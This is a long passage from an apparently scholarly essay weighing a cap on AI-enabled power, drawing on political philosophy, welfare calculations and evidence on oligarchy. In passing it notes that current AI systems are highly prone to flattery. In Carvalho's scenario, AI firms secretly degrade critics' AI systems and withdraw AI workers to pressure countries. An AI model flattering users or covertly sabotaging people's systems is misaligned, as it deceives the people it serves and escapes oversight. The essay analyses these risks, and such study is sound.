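The optimist argues that people blame power for damage done by the struggle to get and keep it. Past rulers were never safe. Losing power could mean torture and death for them and their families, so they fought to keep it. They relied on advisers who told them what they wanted to hear, and they needed their subjects' money and labour. On the optimist's account, Russian nobles mistreated their serfs mainly to stay rich, and some of the worst abuse came from nobles facing ruin. He says he learnt about the period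 entirely by asking AI models. He attributes many other deaths to ignorance. In one Soviet case, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production and had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years.

A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear. She would have an adviser who knew the truth, and she could make everyone else rich without noticing the cost. The optimist thinks most people wish others more good than harm, behave better when they feel safe, and become better people over decades of safety, so he expects secure power to improve an ordinary ruler. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one ruler at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance that the person who gained such power would be truly horrible at 1 to 10 percent. He stresses that he is very unsure of these numbers.

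He also argues that giving many people strong AI would be worse. An AI that can design new weapons and build better AI lets its owner gain far more power, so a single vicious owner could cause a catastrophe. Defence would have to succeed against every kind of attack, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. To prevent attacks altogether, someone would have to monitor everybody closely, and that person or body would then hold the concentrated power that wide access was supposed to avoid.

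Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, and the sceptic thinks this was because the Congolese had less power over him. If a ruler didn't need people's labour, he might treat them as the early United States treated Native Americans. A ruler rich enough to be generous to his favourite creatures could still create new ones that he liked better. Even a well-meaning ruler could impose his religion or ideology on everyone, for example by forcing gay people into conversion therapy.

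The sceptic doesn't expect a wise AI adviser to prevent any of this, because rulers prefer obedient advisers. He cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. An adviser that agreed with everything would also let the ruler lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important. Competition between several such rulers could make things worse, because helping ordinary people uses resources, and the rulers who cared least about them would win.

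He also thinks sharing strong AI widely is less dangerous than the optimist fears, because everyone's defences improve along with the weapons. If somebody makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can design a cure, and larger weapons are easier for large actors to detect. He accepts that these defences might not work against every weapon, but he considers the danger from a few all-powerful rulers much more certain.

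The optimist's claim about character has little evidence behind it. He calls the support from psychology indirect, and nobody has ever held the kind of power he describes. Safety might just as easily remove a ruler's reasons to change, since people often rethink their lives only after something goes wrong. He replies that if the AI is honest by default, the ruler would have to ask it for flattery and would remember asking. But he admits that current AI systems are highly prone to flattery, so his reply depends on AI becoming less so.

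The Leopold example is better evidence because it compares one man's treatment of two groups, but it doesn't separate the effects of power from those of greed. Leopold wanted the Congo's rubber, whereas a ruler with advanced AI might not want anything her subjects had. The two groups also differed in race and in how far they lived from him.

Neither writer discusses a cap, and both give its defenders reasons to worry. The optimist thinks several rivals, each with their own AGI, would be more dangerous than one ruler, and the sceptic thinks competing rulers would neglect their subjects. Five blocs that each stay below 30 percent could be the world they both fear. So a defender of the cap must show that a capped world would be good, as well as that an uncapped one would be risky. She could argue that blocs would fight less if none of them could win everything. She could also use the optimist's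 view that a small group of cooperative people would be safer than one person, because averaging their wishes would make truly horrible aims much less likely to prevail.

### How a good future can miss most of its value

The debate mostly concerns how likely a ruler is to be terrible. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) raises a different worry, that a pleasant future could still be far worse than it might have been. He puts the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century at more than 80 percent, but if humanity does avoid one, he expects a future less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one.

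Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) give these percentages a scale in *No Easy Eutopia* by defining value through gambles. A future is worth half as much as the best one if getting it for sure is as good as a coin toss between the best future and early extinction. They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, have replaced war with bargaining, and have restored the natural environment. They argue that even this could miss most of the value humanity could have achieved.

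A world that everyone likes could still contain a few serious moral mistakes. For example, people might own digital minds that deserve rights. Or they might give digital minds full voting rights and soon be outnumbered, which would be a disaster if human values matter especially. People could also be wrong about what makes a life good, and fill the future with blissful beings who have no friends or projects, or with beings who have friends and projects but no bliss. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of many such factors, so one low score brings down the total. A future that scored 70 percent on each of five factors would have only about 17 percent of the value of the best future.

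Their scale implies that a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction is preferable to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful, though they don't find this intuitively obvious. Anyone who would refuse the gamble has reason to doubt the scale, and can go on thinking that a kind ruler's world is close to the best available.

If the scale is right, it matters whether one ruler would find the narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) disagrees with some readers of its drafts, who thought that even a global dictator might find it, because with superintelligent advice she could work out what is good and then want to bring it about. People who broadly agree today might reach very different views after much longer reflection, just as two people who walk in different directions from the same point are still close together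 after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. A ruler may also not want open-ended advice, since politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry out their plans.

Forethought also doubts that wealth would make a ruler generous. It estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 percent return, that would earn them $800 billion a year, but they give only about $50 billion to philanthropy, roughly 6 percent of that income. This is weak evidence about someone who could have anything she wanted, but it counts against the optimist's view that people become generous once generosity costs them little.

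Forethought thinks a very good future is more likely to come from bargaining. Suppose most people want something like the common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as many happy beings as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. If only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them will hold the best moral view and be able to bargain for it.

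A cap helps with this only if the blocs have varied views inside them. If one person in a hundred holds the best view and each of the five blocs has a single ruler, the chance that at least one of the five rulers holds it is only about 5 percent, compared with 1 percent under one world ruler. The chance is far better if the blocs are open societies where many people have influence. Bargaining is also dangerous, because a bloc that can trade can also make threats, and carrying out even a few could destroy much of the value.

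### When a cap is worth its price

The welfare case for a cap depends on how likely a disaster under a single ruler is, how bad it would be, and how much a cap would lose compared with a good ruler. Suppose a good ruler would produce a world worth 1, a capped world would be worth 0.8, extinction would be worth 0, and a disaster under a bad or mistaken ruler would be worth −*k*, so that *k* measures how much worse than extinction the disaster would be. If the chance of disaster under a single ruler is *p*, the average value of having one is (1 − *p*) − *pk*. The cap is better when this is less than 0.8, that is, when *k* is greater than 0.2/*p* − 1.

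With a 1 percent chance of disaster, the cap is better if *k* is more than 19. At 5 percent, *k* has to be more than 3, and at 10 percent more than 1. The table gives the thresholds for other values of the capped world.

| Chance of disaster under one ruler | Capped world worth 0.9 | Capped world worth 0.8 | Capped world worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | *k* above 9 | *k* above 19 | *k* above 49 |
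| 5 percent | *k* above 1 | *k* above 3 | *k* above 9 |
| 10 percent | *k* above 0 | *k* above 1 | *k* above 4 |

All of these values are assumptions. The table mainly shows that the answer depends heavily on small differences in a probability that nobody can measure. When the capped world is worth 0.8, lowering the chance of disaster from 10 to 5 percent raises the threshold from 1 to 3, but lowering it from 5 to 1 percent raises it from 3 to 19. The optimist's estimate of the chance of getting a truly horrible ruler, 1 to 10 percent, includes all three probabilities.

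The size of *k* depends on the kind of disaster and on how heavily suffering counts. If the ruler's mistake leads to human extinction, *k* is 0, and the cap is better only if the chance of disaster is above 20 percent. If the ruler keeps large numbers of people alive in misery, *k* could be large. In a note, MacAskill mentions unpublished draft work in which he estimates that bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. If a disaster contained as much suffering as the good ruler's world contained happiness, *k* would be between 4 and 10. The cap would then be better at a 5 or 10 percent chance of disaster, but not at 1 percent.

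So far the calculation assumes that a capped world is safe, but rival blocs could start a catastrophic war, or one of them could release something that none of them could control. Suppose the chance of a disaster just as bad is 2 percent under a cap and 5 percent under a single ruler, and the capped world is worth 0.8 if no disaster happens. The threshold for *k* then rises from 3 to about 5.5. If both worlds were equally risky, a single ruler would be the better choice however bad the disaster, because the ruler's good world would still be better than the capped one. A defender of a cap therefore has to show that it reduces the risk of disaster, and can't rely only on how terrible a tyrant might be.

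The value of 0.8 could also be too low. If Forethought is right about bargaining, a capped world with many kinds of people in power could be better than a good ruler's world, and so worth more than 1 on this scale. The cap would then be better even if a ruler could never cause a disaster. It would no longer be insurance, because people would give up nothing to have it.

A cap may also reduce welfare even if no ruler would have appeared without it, because enforcing it takes resources and it may slow down a bloc that would have used its growth well. Suppose these losses lower the world's value by 0.02, the chance of disaster under a single ruler is 5 percent and *k* is 5. A world with a single ruler is then worth 0.70 on average, which is 0.10 less than a world with no ruler and no cap. The cap is worth having only if the chance that someone would otherwise become sole ruler is more than one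 in five. The welfare case therefore depends on the republican's forecast about runaway leaders as well as its own forecast about how they would behave.

The calculation also has to be redone as evidence comes in. If the Director rules well for thirty years, or engineers find a reliable way to verify an AI's motives, *p* should fall, and at some point the cap will give up more expected welfare than it protects. A defender of the cap can reply that *p* should stay higher than the Director's own record suggests, because whoever inherits her AI might be worse.

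### What people will pay to decide for themselves

So far the calculation has ignored that people may care directly about making decisions for themselves. The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much people value this in a laboratory experiment, published as *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). It is hard to measure because people usually have practical reasons to keep control as well. For example, someone may refuse to delegate a decision only because she expects the other person to choose badly.

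In the experiment, one participant could make a choice that affected both players' earnings or hand it over to the other. She stated the least effort the other player would have to put in before she would give up the decision, which was the point at which keeping control and giving it up were equally attractive to her. Later, Bartling, Fehr and Herz offered her lotteries with the same chances and payoffs as the two options, but no decision to make, and measured how much money each was worth to her. If she had cared only about the money, she would have valued the two lotteries equally. A large majority of participants valued the lottery that matched giving up control more highly, so they had been sacrificing money to keep the decision.

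This result supports the welfare case, because a ruler who takes over people's decisions deprives them of something they would pay for. Suppose the loss of control lowers the value of a good ruler's world from 1 to 0.95, and the capped world is still worth 0.8. The cap is then better if *k* is more than about 14 when the chance of disaster is 1 percent, about 2 when it is 5 percent, and about 0.5 when it is 10 percent. If losing control lowered the value by more than 0.2, the cap would be better even with no risk of disaster.

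But the experiment doesn't directly address whether to cap AI-enabled power. Its participants made choices about small sums in a laboratory, and nobody knows whether people would feel the same about who runs the world's AI systems. People also willingly hand over many decisions, for example to doctors and satnavs, and they might become happy to leave most things to an AI that always chose well. The decisions people gave up in the experiment were also their own, whereas a single voter among hundreds of millions has almost no control over what her government does. A kind ruler who left people alone in their private lives might therefore give them more of the control that participants paid for than a bossy democracy would.

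A welfare case that counts people's preference not to live under someone else's power can imply, as the republican case does, that something can be wrong with a kind ruler who never harms anyone. But it treats living under her power as a loss only to the extent that people mind it, so people who stopped minding would lose nothing. It also allows the loss to be outweighed, so a ruler who cured enough diseases could make up for it. On the republican view, people under such a ruler are still unfree, even if they are content and healthier.

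The answer also depends on what welfare is. If it consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences, loss of control matters only when it makes people feel worse, and a ruler who hid her power perfectly would do no harm by having it. If welfare is getting what one wants, people who want to run their own lives are worse off under such a ruler, even if they never find out. On a third view, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and independence from a master could be one. A welfare case built on this view contains the republican complaint, because it counts dependence itself as a harm. But its defender has to persuade people who would be content with a kind ruler that they are wrong about what is good for them.

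## Making the case against oligarchy

The case against oligarchy concerns how a few people come to write the rules that everyone else lives under, whereas the welfare case concerns what a sole ruler would do with power. The argument is that this happens through a feedback loop. An actor with large resources spends some of them on influencing the rules, through donations, lobbying, media or threats to take its business elsewhere. The rules then change in its favour, which protects or increases its resources and leaves it with more to spend next time.

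Suppose an AI company spends $50 million on lobbying and wins an exemption from a rule that would have cost it $500 million a year. Its smaller rivals still have to comply, so it grows at their expense and can afford to spend far more on influence the next year. The cycle continues as long as each round brings in more than it costs, even if nobody in the company wants to rule anyone.

Lawmakers could interrupt the loop without a ceiling. They could ban using money to gain influence, as limits on campaign donations are meant to do, or a later legislature could repeal the favours. But both remedies depend on lawmakers, whom the actor has learnt to influence, and this is the main reason for limiting the resources themselves. Because a ceiling is also a rule, the others have to adopt it while the actor is still too weak to block or rewrite it.

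### From ostracism to upper limits on wealth

Athenian citizens could vote to exile a fellow citizen for ten years without accusing him of any crime. Aristotle discusses this practice, ostracism, in the *Politics* (book III, chapter 13). He explains that democracies cared about equality above all, so they removed people who seemed too powerful because of their wealth, their many friends or some other political strength. He also tells how Periander, the tyrant of Corinth, silently cut off the tallest ears in a cornfield to advise a fellow ruler to remove outstanding citizens. Aristotle adds that strong states treated weaker ones the same way, as Athens did when it humbled Samos, Chios and Lesbos. Athens's treatment of these islands is the reverse of a cap on AI-enabled power, because the stronger state was weakening the others.

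Aristotle sees some justice in ostracism but thinks a lawgiver should design a constitution that never needs it. He also complains that cities used it for factional purposes. Plutarch's account of the last Athenian ostracism, in about 416 BC, supports this complaint. Nicias and Alcibiades, the two leading politicians, were both at risk of exile, so they combined their supporters and had Hyperbolus, a less prominent politician, exiled instead. Blocs A and B could do something similar if enforcing the cap depended on a vote.

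Aristotle makes an exception for a person whose virtue surpasses everyone else's. Nobody would say that the city should expel such a person, he argues, and to rule over him would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. He concludes that the natural course is for everyone to obey him gladly and for him to be king for life. Anyone who cites Aristotle in favour of a cap has to address this passage, because the owner of a friendly AI could claim to be the exception. That claim would be hard to justify, because the exception covers only superiority in virtue. A bloc that is strong because it has more chips is more like the people whom cities expelled for having too much money or too many friends.

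In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), the political theorist John McCormick emphasises Machiavelli's view that the great want to oppress the people, while the people only want not to be oppressed. McCormick infers that elections aren't enough, because the rich tend to win them, and that ordinary citizens need offices closed to the rich, like the tribunes who protected the Roman plebs. For the United States, he imagines a body of 51 citizens, drawn by lot for a year from outside the wealthiest tenth of households, that could veto one law, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision.

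Machiavelli discusses a ceiling on wealth as well as the kind of check that McCormick's tribunes provide. Roman agrarian law limited how much land one citizen could hold. Machiavelli thought that a well-ordered republic should keep its treasury rich and its citizens poor, yet he blamed the fight over this law for the republic's collapse. He added that the nobles' ambition would have ruined Rome much sooner if the plebs hadn't resisted. By the time reformers tried to enforce the limit, powerful families had exceeded it for generations and would not give the land back. This suggests that a cap on AI-enabled power should be enforced before anyone exceeds it.

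In *Oligarchy* (2011), the political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchs as people who control enormous material resources and can use them to protect their fortunes and position. He argues that they mainly want to defend their wealth. They don't have to govern to do this, so oligarchy can exist alongside free elections. In the United States, which Winters calls a civil oligarchy, the state protects property, and the very rich concentrate on shielding their income from taxes with the help of lawyers, accountants and lobbyists.

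Winters describes what oligarchs do, and the philosopher John Rawls gives a reason to object to it. Rawls held that a just society must guarantee the "fair value" of political liberties, meaning that citizens with similar ability and motivation should have roughly equal chances of influencing policy and winning office, whatever their class. He singled out political liberties because public debate has limited room and people who can spend more crowd out the rest. As with power, what matters is how much one has relative to others. Rawls wanted public money for campaigns, limits on donations and taxes that break up large inheritances. He set no ceiling, and because he was writing about citizens of one society, his principle gives a resident of E no claim to a say in what A does.

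In *Having Too Much* (2017), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns defends "limitarianism", the view that nobody should be very rich. One of her arguments is that people with far more money than they need lose little by spending it on politics, and that campaign laws can't fully stop them because money also buys think tanks, newspapers and access. In *Limitarianism* (2024) she suggests a limit of about ten million euros per person. Her limit is an amount of money, while a cap on AI-enabled power is a share. If influence is a contest, as Rawls thought, a share is the better measure, because ten million euros buys less influence when many people have it.

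### Whose wishes American policy follows

The loop depends on the claim that resources give people influence over the rules. The best-known test of this is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, counted the powerful interest groups for and against, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

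Taken separately, the wishes of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups all predicted policy. When Gilens and Page put them into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while those for affluent citizens and interest groups stayed high, at 0.76 and 0.56. With the other two groups held neutral, a change had an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it and a 45 percent chance when four in five did. For average citizens, the chance was about 30 percent however many were in favour. Interest groups also opposed changes more often than they supported them, which fits Winters's idea that the rich are mostly on the defensive.

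Many journalists took this as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, but critics have considerably weakened the result. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, re-examined how often rich and middle-income Americans get their way. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that opposes limits on political spending, the two groups agree about 90 percent of the time, and the rich win 53 percent of the disagreements. On 100 proposals, they would disagree about ten times, and each group would win about five of those disagreements.

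Agreement also makes influence hard to measure. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, reports a correlation of 0.94 between the preferences of the two groups in these data, so nobody can tell whether politicians are listening to one group or both. In related work, Gilens had tried to avoid this problem by looking only at policies on which the groups differed by more than ten points. Enns shows that this choice produces Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in separate sets of data vanishes when the sets are combined.

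A reader's comment on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026) gives an example. Suppose politicians weigh rich and poor equally, and one policy has the support of 70 percent of the rich and 30 percent of the poor, while another has the reverse. Both are equally likely to pass, so greater support among the poor seems to make no difference, and a researcher who looked only at these two policies would conclude that politicians ignore the poor.

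These studies don't settle how much influence the very rich have, because the "affluent" in them had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns points out that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn roughly that much. Gilens and Page thought the affluent were a reasonable stand-in for the very rich, because on 13 survey questions the views of the top 2 percent matched those of the top 10 percent much better than those of the average respondent. Gilens (2012) says in *Affluence and Influence* that the limited evidence suggests the rich hold somewhat more extreme versions of the affluent's views. Enns doesn't accept the affluent as a stand-in, though he too thinks the superrich probably have undue influence.

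Better evidence about them comes from donations. In *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) found that the top 1 percent of donors tripled their share of campaign contributions after the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which freed companies and unions to spend without limit on independent political advertising. Legislators' votes then moved closer to the preferences of the wealthy, especially on fiscal bills and among legislators who relied more on the biggest donors. To test whether money caused this shift, Babenko and colleagues used the deaths of donors, which end contributions for reasons unrelated to how a legislator votes.

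AI companies have also tried to influence policy, with mixed results. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That August, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. The companies have plenty of resources and access, but they have lost an important vote and they disagree with one another. In the United States, wealth may be buying political power that protects it, but that power is still limited.

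### Carvalho's AI black hole

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses a model without equations to describe how what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome, could come about. In the model, Western governments fear falling behind China and badly need growth to pay for pensions and health care. They therefore exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, copyright and data, help pay for development, favour particular companies and protect the leading models from spies. The favoured companies can then raise money more cheaply than anyone else, so they buy power plants, chipmakers and businesses that use AI. Firms that have replaced their staff with AI can't easily go back, so their AI suppliers can raise prices until the suppliers capture most of the profit. Carvalho calls this an economic black hole.

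The companies then gain political power, some of it without lobbying. When people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just as more people need benefits, so the government has to make a deal to tax the AI companies instead. In return, the companies get a say in what it funds. They can also deny a critic access to leading AI systems, or secretly make the critic's systems work worse, which would be hard to prove. They could pressure a foreign country by withdrawing its AI workers, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. They can use this power to win more exemptions, which restarts the loop.

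Much of this depends on leading models staying expensive. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, and Carvalho accepts that cheap models would reduce the companies' power. He thinks companies selling AI applications might gain that power instead, as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the makers of its equipment did. He is less clear about who would be in charge. In his story the government starts the loop for its own reasons, and a government strong enough to grant exemptions may be strong enough to withdraw them, unless it has already merged with the companies.

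Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit economic control as well as protect consumers from high prices, though he proposes no cap. Senator John Sherman argued for America's first federal antitrust law on similar grounds in 1890, warning against "an autocrat of trade". Carvalho shows why control is hard to measure with the example of an investor who buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 percent of their profits. Adding up ownership would therefore badly underestimate how much the investor controls.

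### Where a capped advantage goes

If a cap limited only computing power, an actor might look for an advantage elsewhere. *Why even a civilisation of geniuses would still face capture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum drafted with an AI model, describes a hypothetical society of equally brilliant artificial minds, none of them greedy. One gets ahead and starts to corner the computing power. When the others cap computing power, the advantage moves to better data, more efficient algorithms, control of the machines or influence over whoever writes the rules.

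The post is a thought experiment and offers no evidence that advantages move so easily. DeepSeek's work is some evidence that they can. Carvalho reports that DeepSeek supposedly trained an earlier model on less advanced chips for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what American companies had spent. But finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments, so a cap on compute would slow that too.

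Influence over rule-writing is the most serious problem for the case against oligarchy. A bloc at the limit has a strong reason to spend money on changing how inspectors count chips, so a cap could speed up the conversion of advantage into power that it was meant to prevent. The post recommends limiting every channel through which an advantage becomes power and regulating what advantages can buy. A defender of a cap would therefore need to limit AI-enabled power by several measures at once and restrict donations and lobbying by the actors the cap covers. The post also argues that any rule nobody can revise will eventually become a cage, which is another reason to keep a permanent cap open to amendment.

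### A ruler who keeps the rich in check

Suppose the Director, the ruler with a loyal AI, taxes A's AI companies heavily, bans political donations and never takes advice from the rich. Nobody in A uses wealth to control the rules, but the Director still controls all of them. Machiavelli tells a similar story about Clearchus of Heraclea. The nobles brought him to power to use against the people, but he won the people over by slaughtering the nobles, which rid Heraclea of its oligarchs and left it under a tyrant.

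Winters's account covers some rulers like this. He describes a type of oligarchy in which one man controls the means of violence, protects the other oligarchs' fortunes and grows rich himself, as Suharto did in Indonesia. But the Director protects nobody's fortune and doesn't care about money. Someone could reply that she is an oligarchy of one, because her AI is a resource too and she uses it to keep rules that leave her in charge. That seems fair, but the complaint then becomes that one person controls the rules, wherever her power came from.

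The Director's rule violates Rawls's principle more directly, since her subjects have no chance to influence policy. But a cap on A's share wouldn't give them that chance, since a dictatorship can comply with the cap.

### A democracy with most of the power

Now suppose that A is a well-run democracy with 60 percent and no billionaires. It has no oligarchy at home, and an opponent of oligarchy might welcome its strength, since only a strong state can tax and regulate AI companies. But people outside A live under rules they had no part in making. Whether this counts as oligarchy depends oddly on population. If A has 5 percent of the world's people, its voters are a small minority that uses its resources to control everyone else, as the Athenians did with Samos. If A has 60 percent of the world's people, its voters aren't a few, and the case against oligarchy gives no grounds for objecting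 on behalf of the minority in the other blocs.

An opponent of oligarchy could still argue from risk. People would have a strong incentive to capture the government of a state with most of the world's AI-enabled power, because they would gain control far beyond its borders. Wealthy donors seem to have some influence over an old democracy like the United States, and they would have much more to gain from influencing A. This is a good reason to keep A below the cap, but the argument depends on a prediction, and good campaign laws in A would weaken it.

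### Is this non-domination applied to groups?

Some republicans would say that opposition to oligarchy is just their view applied to a group. If the rich control the law, they have unchecked power to interfere in other people's basic liberties, which is what domination means. McCormick's work partly supports this reading, because he finds his case against the rich in Machiavelli, a hero of the republican tradition. But he thinks Pettit's version of republicanism is too easy on elites.

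The two complaints often overlap, but either can apply without the other. On Lovett and Pettit's account, people who could interfere only by acting together don't dominate anyone until they are ready to act together. Wealthy donors may never reach that point, but if each lobbies for one tax break, the tax system can end up serving the rich without a joint plan. Tax breaks also needn't affect anyone's basic liberties. An opponent of oligarchy can object to all this, but a republican who follows Pettit has much less basis for objecting.

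Non-domination covers cases that opposition to oligarchy misses, such as the Director and the populous democracy. It also covers an actor that no longer needs the rules. Carvalho imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and run its household. The family sells nothing and pays no wages, so the state has hardly anything to tax, and the family needs no lobbyists. If its robots could also defeat the police, its neighbours would be at its mercy, even with no loop between wealth and political influence.

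Whether opposition to oligarchy is a separate ground for a cap depends on why it is wrong for a few people to control the rules. If it is wrong because everyone else is then at their mercy, the ground is non-domination. If it is wrong because the few govern badly, the ground is welfare. Opposition to oligarchy is a separate ground only if an unequal say is unfair in itself, even when the few govern well and threaten nobody. Rawls's fair value of political liberties and Kolodny's demand that everyone have an equal opportunity to influence officials come closest to this view. But the view relies on a democratic ideal, and a cap would also bind people who reject that ideal because they think the wise, the devout or the successful should have more say.

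## Checking whether a cap is neutral between values

Non-domination may appeal to more people than the democratic ideal behind the case against oligarchy, because Pettit presents it as something people can want whatever else they believe. But a rule that everyone has a reason to accept can still burden some people far more than others, so defenders of a cap have to examine its effects as well as their reasons for it.

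### Justification, aim and effect

Political philosophers call a person's view of what is worth pursuing over a whole life her conception of the good. Since the 1980s they have argued about whether a state should be neutral between such conceptions, and John Rawls, Joseph Raz and Will Kymlicka all separated the reasons for a policy from its results. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), builds on their work and offers definitions that come to this:

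- *Neutrality of justification*: a state violates it when its fundamental reason for a policy includes a judgement about how valuable a particular conception of the good is.
- *Neutrality of aim*: a state violates it when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception more or less successful.
- *Neutrality of effect*: a state violates it when a policy makes one conception more or less successful, compared with a suitable baseline, and the state does nothing to offset this for the rivals.

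Raz measured a conception's success in two ways, by how many people hold it and by how easy it is to live by. A state can also meet one standard of neutrality while violating another. Suppose it subsidises churches because it thinks churchgoers commit fewer crimes. It aims to make Christianity more successful, but not because it thinks a Christian life is better than other lives.

No state achieves neutrality of effect, which Rawls thought impracticable. Kymlicka's example was civil liberties, which let every group advertise its way of life, so unattractive ways of life lose members. In *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, Lovett and Whitfield (2013) add that a law on humane slaughter may make kosher food more expensive although nobody meant to burden Jews. They also note that any system of property, from libertarian to Leninist, makes some lives easier to pursue than others.

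Neutrality of justification is too easy to achieve. Patten imagines legislators who make the majority's religion official only because they expect this to increase citizens' respect for the state. They haven't judged the religion to be true or valuable, so their justification is neutral, but most people would call the policy biased. Patten therefore proposes a further standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. If a council opens a field to any team sport, it treats softball and cricket equally, even if the town has too few cricketers for a match.

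A cap can single people out even though the same ceiling applies to every actor. The ban on building minarets that Swiss voters approved in 2009 applies to everybody, but only Muslims build minarets. Similarly, only some people's ideals require an actor to hold more than 30 percent of AI-enabled power. But a cap's defenders, unlike the ban's, needn't have those people in mind. If diplomats chose 30 percent to stop a devout bloc with 35 percent from spreading its faith, the cap would violate neutrality of aim, whatever reasons they gave in public.

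There may not be a single correct standard among these. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, treats state neutrality as "a pluralist notion" with several parts, including effects. On this view, a cap could be neutral in its reasons but biased in its effects, and neither finding would override the other.

### Can people with any aims want non-domination?

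Pettit holds that people can want non-domination whatever their conception of the good, which makes it what Rawls calls a primary good, like money or basic rights. This is plausible for most people. A nun and a trade unionist may have different aims, but each can pursue them better if nobody can stop her at will. Moen (2023) reports in *Republicanism as critique of liberalism* that Pettit called republican freedom "a neutral political ideal" in 1997. Pettit also had a practical reason for wanting a neutral state, since he thought that a state trying to reshape people's preferences would create more arbitrary interference than it prevented.

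Lovett and Whitfield doubt that republicans can be this neutral. Republicans usually say that domination is bad because people can't flourish under it, which is already a view of the good life, though a thin one. It also gives republicans a reason to discourage ways of life built on dominating others. A republican state could therefore favour some ways of life over others, for example by encouraging people to take part in politics. Rawls would object that reasonable people will always disagree about the good, because the evidence is complex and they weigh it differently. Lovett and Whitfield think republicans can't use this objection, because their own theory relies on a judgement about the good. This doesn't seem to follow, because someone can be confident that nobody flourishes as a slave and still doubt that anyone knows whether a life in politics is better than a life spent gardening.

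Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, reports that Lovett and Whitfield (2016) argue that republicanism is not neutral in its effects or in its treatment of different conceptions of the good, but does satisfy a weaker principle of toleration. This principle forbids putting any worthwhile conception at a special disadvantage, and excludes only conceptions that could never benefit the people who hold them. Even this weaker standard is a problem for a cap, because many people have found meaning in serving an authority they believed should rule the world, and it's hard to say that their ideal could never benefit them.

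Moen argues that whether republican freedom is neutral depends on what it demands of citizens. On Pettit's moderate version, citizens can get on with their lives as long as they are ready to act if "the red lights go on". In Moen's view, this version is neutral but calls for the same institutions as the freedom that Carter and Kramer defend, on which only actual prevention makes people unfree. A more demanding version would have citizens search for abuses of power and disapprove of neighbours who didn't. It would protect people better but favour the politically active way of life.

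The moderate version suits a defender of a cap better. Moen's criticism of it also helps her, because people who reject Pettit's theory of freedom could then support the same rule. A cap may also require less vigilance from citizens than checks on conduct do, because breaches of a cap are easier to detect.

Charles Larmore made a more basic criticism in a 2001 article on Pettit. He thinks the objection to arbitrary power depends on respect for persons, a moral principle liberals share, which requires that the people bound by a political rule can see reasons for it. If he is right, non-domination can't be the foundation of the case for a cap, and anyone who rejects the principle of respect has no reason to accept conclusions that depend on it.

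Such a foundation doesn't have to be neutral, though. Patten compares a neutral state to a country that stays out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it values its friendship with Sweden. The country's conduct is neutral even though its reason isn't. Patten's own reason for state neutrality is that everyone should have a fair opportunity to pursue the conception of the good they actually hold, and he doesn't claim that this reason is neutral.

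Pettit's claim is nearly right. The exception is someone whose ideal life is complete and irrevocable obedience. A republican state can let her take a vow, but it can't force her to keep it, since that would give her superior the kind of power republicans object to. She can have only obedience she is free to abandon, which she may think is worth much less.

### Does "arbitrary" contain a moral judgement?

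The best-known objection to the neutrality of non-domination is that deciding whether power is "arbitrary" requires a moral judgment. On Pettit's 1997 account, power is arbitrary unless it is forced to track people's interests. This seems to imply that the state dominates a jailed burglar, who has an interest in going free. Pettit's answer was that only common interests count, meaning those that people can state in public without embarrassment because they are compatible with treating others as free and equal. Critics reply that nobody can apply this test without first deciding what treating people as free and equal requires, which is a moral question. If so, the claim that the state dominates the burglar is partly a moral judgment, and people with different moral views could disagree about whether it's true.

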